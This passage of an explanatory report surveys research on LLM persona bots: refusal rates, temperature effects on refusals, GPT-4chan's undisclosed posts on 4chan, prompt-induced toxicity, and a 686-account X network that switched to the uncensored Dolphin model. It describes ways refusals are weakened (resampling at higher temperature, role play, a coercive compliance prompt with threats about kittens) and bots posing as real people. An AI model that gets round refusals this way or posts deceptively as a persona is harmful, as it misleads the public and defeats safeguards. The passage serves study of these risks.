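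The experiment's most important finding for anyone worried about uncensored models is that a partisan persona did not need one. Ordinary releases with their refusal training intact wrote aggressive, sarcastic far-right and far-left posts every time. In Sokhansanj's tests, by contrast, unaltered models complied with fewer than a fifth of requests for plainly harmful material.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how ten models adapt to biographies that include political preferences. It reports first-attempt refusal rates below 1% for all of the seven open-weight models except two generations of Llama, and above 1% for all three closed models.

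In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sent 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics to 56 models and found that refusals depended heavily on the topic. On average, the models fulfilled 9% to 11% of requests in the three most refused categories, which included harassment, and 74% to 80% in the three least refused, which included promoting a religion or an ethical belief. A Dolphin model fulfilled more than 90% of the requests overall. These models are now old, but the pattern fits Olejnik's result.

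### How far to trust the grades

No human rated any of the replies. Because Qwen both wrote and graded, it might have favoured its own work, but there is no sign that it did. It gave its own replies the lowest average fidelity of the four models, whether or not it had read the thread, and classed the fewest of them as extreme. (It could still have been too generous, if they deserved even less.)

Olejnik repeated the grading at a temperature of 0, and the scores moved by at most 0.06 points. This shows that the AI judge was consistent, but not that its scores were accurate. For example, a judge that relied on a crude stereotype of far-left activists would consistently give high scores to crude imitations of them.

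Evidence on the reliability of AI judges is mixed. *PersonaEval* (2025) asked models to identify which character was speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were correct about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an AI judge's ratings of persona dialogues with one human's. The ratings matched exactly for 64% of the items and were within one point on a five-point scale for 94%. Errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of replies, unless the judge tended to err in one direction.

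*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for AI judges. Seven models played people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three AI judges rated the symptoms in the texts, and five psychologists rated a sample of 20. The average ratings of the two groups agreed at 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. So AI judges can recognise a persona reliably, at least when they have a clinical checklist, but they may find political sarcasm in 300 characters harder to judge.

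Olejnik's experiment also generated only single replies, and even a rebuttal was only the third message in its thread. His suggestion that small models keep up a persona "across threads and over time" therefore goes beyond what he tested. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 18-turn conversations and found that judges saw less of the persona as the conversation went on. Ratings of the strongest ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between the sixth turn and the last, although the models kept describing their own symptoms in the same way. The fall was 4.8 points for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

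Olejnik also did not measure persuasion. A reply can match its persona perfectly and still convince nobody, or strike readers as a caricature. He built only part of the "propaganda factory" in the paper's title. He automated the writing and grading, using old threads from one English-language forum, but he posted nothing and did not have to get past any platform's defences. He acknowledges that his statements about real campaigns are projections. He did establish that the writing is no longer an obstacle for somebody with a good home computer.

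### Temperature and refusals

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely, so it might make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested this with 876 harmful requests and four ordinary open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request five times at each of four temperatures, with no system prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hosted Anthropic model, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

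The table shows how often a request "flipped", meaning that its five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label. Percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 15% | 20% | 23% |

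Refusals became less predictable as the temperature rose, but most requests still got the same label every time. On average, flips rose from 7.8% of requests at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. Larsen's stability index, the share of responses that received the most common label for their request, fell only from 0.977 to 0.942.

At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely word, so there should be no flips. Larsen attributes the flips that did occur partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor, which can change which word is most likely, and partly to the judge, Claude. In nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature, all five responses had exactly the same text, but Claude labelled them differently.

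Responses were least stable on topics where the rules are vague. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 20% of those about misinformation and none of those about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword, and only 30 concerned misinformation, so the figure for that topic is rough.

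Responses were less stable at a temperature of 1, but full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the text may have become too incoherent to help anyone, in which case the low figure would not indicate better safety. This is plausible for small models, but Larsen did not test it, and models usually write readable text at a temperature of 1, which is a common default.

The flips matter most to people who can repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model complied fully at least once in 20 attempts, and the median number of attempts needed in those cases was two. A test that sends each request only once will miss some of these failures. In the other 87% of combinations, the model never complied fully at any temperature, so raising the temperature is a poor substitute for using an uncensored model.

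SORRY-Bench reported similar results in 2024. When Xie and colleagues reran six models at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.7, the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled changed by −3 to +5 points. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety had more effect, cutting the share by 8 to 16 points in the five models tested. Rewriting the requests as role play changed it by −4 to +30 points, with the largest increase in a Mistral model that already fulfilled two thirds of them. So a persona can weaken some models' refusals, though it had little effect on those of Llama 3 and Gemma.

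### Temperature and opinions

Temperature could also change a persona's usual view, or at least how often its answers depart from that view. Simulated surveys are convenient for testing this because the same persona answers the same question many times.

Williams and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small open-weight Microsoft model, at temperatures from 0.6 to 1, using the World Values Survey personas described earlier. Over that range, the average variance of the persona-prompted answers rose only from 0.068 to 0.078, which was still less than among real people. The answers came somewhat closer to the real ones as the temperature rose, but the model also failed more often to give a usable answer.

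Each persona answered each of the 193 questions 500 times at a temperature of 0.9. The liberal persona gave the same valid answer every time on 17 questions, and the conservative persona did so on 10. Such repetition is expected when the model scores one answer far above the others. At a temperature of 1, an answer that trails by ten points comes up about once in 22,000 draws.

Fine-tuning increased the variety of answers more than raising the temperature did. Versions of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts by the group being imitated had a variance of 0.104 at a temperature of 0.6, higher than the persona-prompted model reached at any setting. They sometimes showed more disagreement than the real group has. They also produced more invalid answers, especially at high temperatures.

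Temperature had almost no effect in a much larger simulation. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) gave models the profiles of more than 10,000 real Europeans and had them answer questions about AI as those people. It repeated the exercise with three hosted models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average attitude stayed within about 0.02 points of its value at 0.5. Switching models mattered far more. On one set of questions about the effects of AI at work, Google's model averaged 2.96 and xAI's 2.39.

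The answers of individual simulated people changed more than the averages. The correlation between a person's scores at a temperature of 0.5 and at another temperature ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Some of that change would occur even at the same temperature, because each run samples words at random. The companies also scale temperature differently, so a setting of 1 may not be equally random in all three models, or in a local one.

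*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the two effects separately by having models answer moral questions as many different personas. As the temperature rose, repeated answers from one persona quickly became less consistent, but the differences between personas changed only moderately. In a test of simulated design preferences, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found no significant effect of lowering the temperature to 0.2. At both temperatures, results differed significantly from real people's preferences in about 40% of tasks. A different type of persona prompt raised that to 91%.

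*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) seems to conflict with this. It tested whether groups of AI agents could agree on how to label pieces of text. Higher temperatures made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, while clashing personalities did so in only three. But temperature controls how much the agents' answers vary, which directly affects whether they agree. The result matters to anyone running several bots that have to cooperate, but it doesn't show that temperature can move a persona from one side of an argument to the other.

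### Prompt, model and chance

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in their ADHD ratings came from each source. The persona accounted for 89.5%, the choice of model for 2.6% and the exact wording of the prompt for 0.6%. The remaining 7.2% was variation between repeated runs, including all the variation from random sampling. They left each model at its default temperature, so the last figure is only a rough guide to how much an operator could change the ratings by adjusting the temperature.

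The persona's share is so large partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones. Far-left and far-right personas differ just as sharply, so the comparison is fair for political bots at those extremes, but less fair for two moderates who differ slightly on tax.

Models also seem to pick up political views easily from a prompt. In *Framing the Narrative*, a stated political preference explained between 12% and 37% of the variation in open-weight models' answers, after allowing for the other factors. No other characteristic in the biographies, such as race, gender, age or education, explained more than 2%.

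The prompt is not always the largest source of variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) did the same kind of calculation for creative tasks. The prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of the output, the model 41% and chance 11%. For the quantity of output, the prompt explained only 4%, the model 51% and chance 34%. Olejnik's results fit this, since his models differed most clearly in how well they kept to the requested length.

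The prompt largely determines which side a persona bot takes and how aggressively it argues. The model has more influence on the length and quality of the posts, and some on how extreme they are. Temperature mainly affects how much the posts differ from each other. A hundred replies from a far-left persona will vary more in wording at a temperature of 1 than at 0.2, but nearly all will still be far left.

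## Abusive language from training and from prompts: GPT-4chan and simulated X users

A language model can become abusive through training on abusive text or through a prompt that gives it an abusive character. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, trained GPT-4chan to imitate one of the internet's most hateful message boards and set it to post there. In later experiments with prompts, ordinary models also became abusive, sometimes without being asked to.

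### GPT-4chan

4chan is a website of anonymous message boards. Its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, is full of racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on a collection of these posts that researchers had published. The collection contained 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), and 134.5 million posts over three and a half years, according to Fortune (2022).

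GPT-J had not been trained to refuse requests, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who criticised the project, told Vice that he could not have used OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 because its guardrails prevented this kind of bot. Kilcher called the finished model "good, in a terrible sense" because it captured the board's mixture of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust.

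Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were automated. They wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022). By Kilcher's own count, about 15,000 of these came within 24 hours, more than 10% of everything posted on the board that day. His figures are plausible, since the training data averages about 105,000 posts a day and 15,000 is 14% of that. Vice reported nine bots and Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reported ten, so each bot averaged more than one post a minute over those 24 hours.

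Users took about two days to work out that something was wrong. Posts on /pol/ carry a national flag, and one very busy poster appeared to be in the Seychelles. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) reports that users named it "seychelles anon". It also left many blank replies, because real users often post a picture without any text, and the bots copied this habit but couldn't post pictures. According to The Next Web, some users suspected a bot, while others blamed undercover government officials. Kilcher switched the Seychelles bot off after 48 hours, but most users hadn't realised that there were others. Engadget reports that users were still accusing one another of being bots after he had stopped all the bots.

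Hateful posts were normal on /pol/, so GPT-4chan's abusive language did not reveal that it was a bot. On a site with stricter rules, moderators might have removed many of its posts for their wording before anyone wondered who was writing them.

### Hugging Face's response

Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, after contacting the company. The argument on the model's page began when Cramer, posting as KCramer, asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had let the bots write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that the experiment on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate". He had still let the model stay, on condition that its page carried clear warnings and that visitors could not try the model there. He thought researchers could learn from it about the limits of such models and about places like 4chan.

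After more objections, the company rushed out a "gate" to control who could download the model, and soon blocked downloads altogether. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that it kept the block because it could not find a licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. By then, people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere.

### The dispute over harm

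Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. Oakden-Rayner objected that Kilcher had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to hateful text without their consent, and that anyone could now download the model and do the same. Medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Oakden-Rayner wanted a similar system for models like this one.

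Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that the project was a prank, that nobody on 4chan was hurt and that his bots were milder than the board's human users. He had kept the bots' code private, and told The Verge that this code was the hard part of the engineering.

Kilcher's argument is stronger as a defense of the posts than of the model's release. The board was already full of such material, and his critics produced no evidence that the bots had changed what its readers thought or did. But anyone who downloaded GPT-4chan could use it elsewhere. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that others could build a hate-speech bot from GPT-J, but that Kilcher had saved them the work of training it. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that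 the harm was so foreseeable that nobody should have to wait for proof of it.

Kilcher also said it was "quite hard to make GPT-4chan say something targeted". This is believable, because the model was trained to continue threads from /pol/, not to follow instructions. But a bot that is hard to aim at a particular person can still flood a forum. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who wrote for the Red Cross, was more worried about volume, since one person had posted 30,000 comments in a few days.

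Kilcher's best scientific result was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, considers this a legitimate contribution, because a test such a model does well on can't be a good measure of truthfulness. The Gradient gives the result less weight, because all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the fine-tuning may simply have made the answers more random. In any case, Kilcher could have published the scores without publishing the model.

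Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public condemnation of Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively on a public board. By 5 July 2022, 360 people had signed it. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. Two of the signatories, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, had helped to compile the data Kilcher used to train the model.

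Vee asks whether the people who supply open data and models share the responsibility, and whether there is an "AI community" whose rules could bind a YouTuber working alone. Most of the signatories came from universities and technology companies, where ethics boards or managers can stop a project, but Kilcher answered to neither. He told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would be for starting the project, because he could have spent the time on something with a better outcome.

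### Imitating real people on X

GPT-4chan took roughly three months to develop, according to The Gradient, whereas a prompt can produce a character in minutes. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such characters resemble real people. They selected 1,186 users who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election and had models answer the same posts these users had answered, so that they could compare each artificial reply with a real one.

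They used a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: Google's Gemini and Gemma, Mistral, and DeepSeek. The smaller models have 4 to 7 billion parameters and would run on a home computer. None of the six was uncensored.

In one condition, the prompt described the user only by a number for political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other condition replaced the number with the user's username, profile text and 30 past posts. Both prompts specified a reply of at most 100 characters that suited the profile, and neither contained a request for anger, insults or extreme views.

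The past posts made the models far more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, the share of its replies that matched their leaning rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

A 95% match overstates how consistently real partisans support their party. Nudo and colleagues used a classifier to label 50 of each user's posts as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0), and counted anyone with an average above 0.25 as a Republican. A user with 15 pro-Republican posts and 35 neutral ones would average 0.3 and count as a Republican. A faithful imitation of that user would support the Republicans in about 30% of its replies.

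The classifier labelled 48% of the real users' replies as neutral, and a smaller share of the models' replies. The table gives the percentage of neutral replies for each model, with all the users combined.

| Model | Neutral replies, leaning only | Neutral replies, profile and past posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 (4.3B) | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral (123B) | 57% | 13% |
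| Mistral (7B) | 27% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 54% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V2 (7B) | 44% | 13% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose replies became more neutral with the fuller profile. All the others ended up with less than half the real users' share of neutral replies.

### Generative exaggeration

Nudo and colleagues call this distortion "generative exaggeration". A model reproduces a person's most noticeable traits more often, or more strongly, than the person does. The rainbow emoji, for example, appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and the hashtags #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often.

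One of the study's examples shows that a model can use the right slogans without replying coherently to a post. Someone had posted a warning to people who refused to vote for Biden. The real user, who opposed Biden, told the poster to think again before voting for him. The small Google model's imitation of that user's reply began by agreeing with the post, then complained about the radical left and called Biden "Sleepy Joe" and a menace.

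Nudo and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to give slogans and party labels extra weight because these strongly predict the words around them. They therefore attribute the exaggeration to training rather than to the wording of their prompts. They may be right, but they tried only two prompts and did not train any models themselves, so the experiment can't settle it. Thirty posts about an election might also make politics look like the person's main interest, and a prompt with a wider selection could produce a calmer character. They acknowledge that a user's general posts might have given different results.

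They also report that the models exaggerated both sides but caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The general exaggeration is much better established than this asymmetry, for which the evidence is mixed. Certain political hashtags were slightly more overused in pro-Republican replies, but all six models inflated total hashtag use more in pro-Democratic ones. Real users put about 3 hashtags in every 100 pro-Democratic replies and 4 in every 100 pro-Republican ones. DeepSeek V3, given the fuller profile, used 65 and 54, about 19 and 14 times the real rates. Hashtags are only one sign of caricature, so the models may still have caricatured right-leaning users more in other ways.

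### Abuse that nobody asked for

The fuller profile also made the models ruder. Nudo and colleagues scored every reply with Perspective API, a widely used program that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. They counted scores above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. Models that knew only a user's leaning produced very few toxic replies. When the models also had the user's past posts to imitate, they produced more, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

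A second measure compared each reply's toxicity score with those of the 30 posts in its prompt. A reply that scored at least as high as 24 of the 30 was at the 80th percentile. A model that reproduced a user's normal range would centre on about the 50th percentile, but nearly all the models centred higher. Replies from Google's models often reached the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as the most toxic post in the prompt.

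Most models could score higher than the users' posts without exceeding the 5% rate because most of those posts were mild. If somebody's posts typically score 0.1, a reply that scores 0.3 is unusually rude for that person but still well below 0.6. Some of the difference could come from the task rather than the models, since people may be ruder when they answer a political post than when they write their own. Olejnik similarly found more extreme content when his personas had an opponent to answer.

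Abuse was part of the character Kilcher set out to build with GPT-4chan, but in this experiment it was a side effect of asking for a convincing imitation of a partisan. An operator who wants a lively campaigner may therefore get insults as well, even from a model with its refusal training intact. Checking system prompts for harmful instructions, as researchers did on exposed servers, would miss this kind of bot because its prompt contains none. Most of the replies were not toxic, however, and an operator who wanted constant abuse would have to ask for it.

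### Asking for an unpleasant character

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to have four hosted Chinese models imitate the speech of various characters. Some were simple types, from a good person to a nasty one, and others were historical figures, politicians or athletes. Each model was asked to comment on each of 240 social groups, defined by traits such as age, region, religion or disability. The requests ranged from neutral ones to explicit requests for toxic statements. The four models produced more than 1.4 million texts at a temperature of 1.

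To measure the effect of a character, Liu and colleagues calculated a toxicity ratio:

r = toxicity with the persona / toxicity without a persona

Both scores come from Perspective API and concern the same request about the same social group. A ratio of 1 means the persona made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the score. Liu and colleagues then took the median over all the groups. The table shows the strongest effects they describe for the simple characters.

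| Model | Toxicity ratio | Persona | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Above 40 | Dreadful person | Say something good |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Above 10 | Nasty person | Less provocative requests |
| Qwen-Turbo | About 9.4 | Hateful person | Say something toxic |
| Hunyuan-Standard | About 1 to 1.3 | Horrible person | Say something toxic |

The models clearly differ, but the ratio exaggerates the effect in Ernie. No score can exceed 1, so a ratio above 40 is possible only if the score without a persona was below 0.025. Dividing by such a small number turns a moderate increase into a very large ratio. Liu and colleagues also estimated the average increase for the simple characters, including the good and normal ones, at about 0.22 points for Ernie, 0.145 for Qwen and 0.075 for Hunyuan. By that measure, the effect in Ernie was about one and a half times as large as in Qwen and three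 times as large as in Hunyuan.

Negative characters raised toxicity most in all four models, while a good person made almost no difference. Even "a normal person" raised it moderately, which suggests that dropping the default assistant persona can make a model somewhat ruder, whichever character replaces it. In DeepSeek, dictators of the first millennium produced the largest average increase, nearly 0.4 points.

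Refusals complicate the comparison because Liu and colleagues scored only the answers that weren't refusals. In a test with repeated requests, Hunyuan initially refused nearly half and DeepSeek about 7%. Hunyuan's ratio may therefore be low partly because it refused the requests that would have produced the worst answers. The simple character personas made Qwen and Ernie refuse less often but DeepSeek more often.

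These results may not apply exactly to local models. Local models lack any filters that the four companies add, and uncensored ones would answer more of the requests that Hunyuan refused.

### What toxicity scores miss

Perspective API treats a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that readers would probably leave the conversation. This measures rudeness, but much of the harm on social platforms comes from politely worded posts. When Cramer gave GPT-4chan's public demo a sentence about climate change, it responded with a conspiracy theory about Jews and the Rothschild banking family. The same theory written in the style of a newspaper column could get a low toxicity score. Perspective API also doesn't check facts, so false claims get low scores if they are polite.

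A toxicity classifier can also flag harmless text, such as affectionate swearing between friends or an insult quoted in order to complain about it. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers they used for toxicity and political leaning may be biased. Liu and colleagues warn that Perspective API may miss cultural nuances in Chinese, which matters because their study examines how models talk about Chinese social groups.

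The score also doesn't account for who reads the text, which affects how much harm it does. An insult aimed at nobody in particular may score the same as one that a bot sends to a named person every hour.

Human judgement is not necessarily better. Cramer tried the GPT-4chan demo four times, found the output "off the rails" three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few for such an estimate, and her starting texts differed from those the bots saw on /pol/. Even scoring all 30,000 posts accurately would still have meant assessing each one separately. With a threshold of 0.6, none of the thousands of posts that might each score 0.5 would count as toxic, although together they could easily drive people away from a small forum.

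## The 686 accounts on X that switched from OpenAI's model to Dolphin

The best-documented use of an uncensored model for persona bots on a social platform was political rather than abusive. In 2024, accounts on X posed as ordinary American conservatives and replied to strangers' posts about elections and sport. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report (Linvill and Warren, 2024), identified at least 686 of these accounts and more than 130,000 posts. The operator seems to have started with OpenAI's hosted model and switched to the uncensored Dolphin model in June.

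The report's summary dates the start of the network to March 2024, but the main text dates the first post to 23 January. The January date is probably better, since it refers to a particular post.

### Conservatives who only replied

Every account had a European-sounding first name and surname. Most had no biography, and the rest signalled conservative tastes with phrases such as "Christ is King!" or "Girl Mom :)". The profile pictures included Donald Trump, Christian symbols, military images, traditional families and simple cartoons. Many banner images matched the profile pictures in style or theme, which persuaded Linvill and Warren that a person had made at least some of the design choices.

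The accounts had 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake, so almost nobody would have seen an ordinary post. The network therefore posted only replies, which appear on X beneath the post they answer, where that post's readers may see them. The bots did not answer anyone who responded to them, so no exchange ran long enough for the model to drift out of character.

Much of the output was not political. The bots also replied to posts about professional and college football, hockey, basketball and baseball, probably to make the accounts look real to users, X or both. Linvill and Warren do not say how many of the 130,000 posts were about sport, so the number of political posts is unknown.

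The accounts averaged about 190 posts each. New accounts joined at a steady rate over nearly eight months, so a typical one probably posted once or twice a day, which would be normal for a real user.

### The candidates and issues

The political replies were mostly opinions and seldom outright falsehoods. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make candidates and causes look either more or less popular than they were.

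| Target | The network's position | Timing and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | For Trump, against Biden and then Harris | Mostly from late June, with over 1,000 replies on several days |
| Ohio Republican primary, Senate | For Frank LaRose, against Bernie Moreno | Over 1,200 posts; vote on 19 March |
| Arizona Republican primary, House | For Blake Masters, against Abraham Hamadeh | Over 2,800 posts; vote on 30 July |
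| Tammy Baldwin, Democratic senator | Against | Throughout, apart from a break in May and June |
| Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown, Democratic senators | Against | Short periods in May and June |
| World Health Organization's pandemic treaty | Against | May |
| North Carolina's voter identification law | For | Three periods between late March and early September |

Linvill and Warren count seven races: one for president, five for the Senate and one for the House. In his NBC News story about the report, *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, Collier counts four Senate races and two primaries in addition to the presidential election. The two counts agree because Linvill and Warren count Ohio's Senate seat twice, once for the Republican primary and once for the later attacks on Brown.

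The targets do not fit a simple campaign for Trump. In Ohio, the network opposed Moreno, whom Trump had endorsed, and in Arizona, Trump had endorsed both men. Moreno and Hamadeh both won. Some of the other targets overlapped. For instance, the May posts against the pandemic treaty were also the first attacks on Casey, Tester and Brown, criticising the three senators over the treaty.

### Identifying the models from leaks

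On 7 May 2024, one of the accounts replied to Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offered to answer questions. From June, replies included phrases such as "Dolphin here!" and "Dolphin, the uncensored AI tweet writer". Evidently nobody was reading the posts before they went out.

At least one version of Dolphin was especially prone to such leaks. *Dolphin 2.9 Mixtral 8x22b*, that version's download page by Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes, warned that a fault in the training data made the model talk too much about its system message. Nobody knows which version the network used.

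The most distinctive leaks mentioned kittens. Linvill and Warren traced them to a system prompt that Hartford had published on his blog. The prompt contains an order to comply with every request, backed by absurd rewards and threats, one of which involves kittens. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford explained that he had written it to make an already uncensored model even more compliant. He had also noticed that the model sometimes mentioned the kittens in its answers.

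The Clemson explanation is convincing because nothing else obviously explains why a reply about politics would mention kittens, and Hartford had seen the same prompt produce similar remarks. The prompt was public, so the match suggests only that the operator copied it, not that Hartford was involved in the network.

The prompt did not always work. In one leaked reply, the model declined to write the tweet, then added a note claiming the answer complied with the request and would save kittens. A reader of Hartford's post who had used the prompt also complained that the model had refused. Hartford replied that the original model underneath Dolphin "still has it's opinions".

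A model's statement about who made it is weaker evidence, because such statements are often wrong. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found these errors in 7 of 27 models. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 newer models with questions designed to cause them. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Some newer models still make these errors, though presumably less often in ordinary use.

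Krishna and Jain suspect that models misidentify themselves because they were trained on another model's answers. Li and colleagues compared models' outputs and concluded that the models that misidentified themselves were not copies of the ones they named. Either way, the reply to Brown could have come from another company's model. It could even have come from Dolphin, which was trained partly on GPT-4's answers.

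The simplest explanation for the name Dolphin is that the operator was running Dolphin. Another model might also use the name if it were given Hartford's prompt, which tells the model that it is Dolphin, but few people would have a reason to do that.

An error message can be a firmer test of which model a bot uses than a name. *PromptPasta* (2025), an investigation of a similar network by Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes an error message that a bot posted by accident. Alethea's analysts tried several models and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could produce exactly the same message, but they did not consider the match conclusive. Linvill and Warren do not report such a test.

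People can also fake a leak. On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of credit for GPT-4o, and the post spread widely. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that somebody had probably written the message by hand, because its code was invalid and the model's name was wrong. However, the hoaxer had used OpenAI's models for earlier posts by the same account, which picked arguments about subjects as varied as motorcycles and whether the world is flat.

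One strange post from one account proves little, but the Clemson researchers had many leaks and also connected the accounts through metadata, the content of the replies and the people the bots replied to. Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who reviewed the findings for NBC, supported the method and pointed out that the bots often invented hashtags. When NBC searched for #VoteFrankLaRose, which one bot had used, it found only one other post using it, from 2018.

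Leaks helped the researchers find many of the accounts. Bots that never leaked anything would have been harder to spot, which is one reason to treat 686 as a minimum.

### What the instructions covered

Many leaks were notes the model generated on how its reply met the instructions, and they partly show what the operator had asked for.

Some of the instructions dealt with viewpoint. According to one note, the user wanted a response from a right-wing perspective, and a fragment of another instruction required the tweet to urge people to oppose the pandemic treaty. There were also rules about form, such as keeping replies within a character limit and not repeating the post being answered. The instructions evidently varied, since one ruled out hashtags and emojis while, according to a different note, the user had asked for hashtags.

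The operator had also banned certain topics. A reply about a baseball player came with a note that it did not mention gambling, and one about border security came with a note that it did not mention Israel. Linvill and Warren do not explain either ban. The operator may have banned gambling to keep replies to sports posts off the subject of betting.

One reply, labeled "Unbiased tweet", praised Trump's economic record and attributed Kamala Harris's support to misleading media coverage. The label may be another leak from Hartford's prompt, which describes the model as unbiased.

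These notes are the model's paraphrases of its instructions and may be inaccurate. They also do not show which rules were in the system prompt and which the software sent with each new post, though the repeated mentions of format suggest that at least some were standing rules. None of the notes that Linvill and Warren quote mentions a name, age, family or home town, so the model may have received little more than a political position, with the profile supplying the rest of the character.

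The leaks don't include the sampling temperature, because it is a setting in the program and not part of the text given to the model. The variety of the replies doesn't indicate the temperature either, because each reply answered a different post.

The leaks also don't show where the model was running. OpenRouter, a service that offers many models over the internet, lists a version of Dolphin with a release date of 8 June 2024 (*Dolphin 2.9.2 Mixtral 8x22B*, 2024). The operator may have used a service like this, which could have cut off their access, or run the model on a rented server or a home computer.

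### Why the operator may have switched

There is little evidence that the operator switched because OpenAI's model was refusing too many requests. The leaked reply to Brown was an offer of help, not a refusal, and by then the network had already published its posts about the Ohio primary. The operator might equally have wanted a cheaper model, or OpenAI might have closed the account. OpenAI declined to comment to NBC.

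The network's output rose sharply from mid-June, the month it switched to Dolphin. The new model may have removed some limit on what the bots could post, but the first Biden-Trump debate was also approaching, which gave an operator interested in the election good reason to post more.

If OpenAI's model wrote the posts before June, the operator used a hosted model with all its safeguards to attack candidates under false names for months. The Dolphin posts that Linvill and Warren quote are no more extreme than such a campaign requires. In them, the accounts call the left's agenda an attack on democracy, demand a border wall and look forward to a hockey game. Olejnik's unaltered models wrote harsher partisan replies and never refused. The operator probably did not need an uncensored model such as Dolphin for most of these posts.

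### Four reactions per hundred posts

By the middle of September, the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes. For 130,000 posts, that gives

(2,453 + 3,131) / 130,000 = 0.043

or about four reactions per hundred posts. Each account received about eight reactions in total.

Views were more common than reactions, and a typical post received several dozen, according to Linvill and Warren. If that means 30 to 60 and the typical post is close to the average, the whole network received roughly 4 to 8 million views, with about one reaction for every 700 to 1,400 views. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* gives figures for a similar network in 2025 that appear to average 38 views per reply, so the range is plausible.

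Linvill and Warren accept that no single account made much difference. They argue that replying to other people's posts guarantees each bot a few views at little cost, and that these views add up across hundreds of bots. They compare the replies, which people notice as they pass through a thread, to yard signs.

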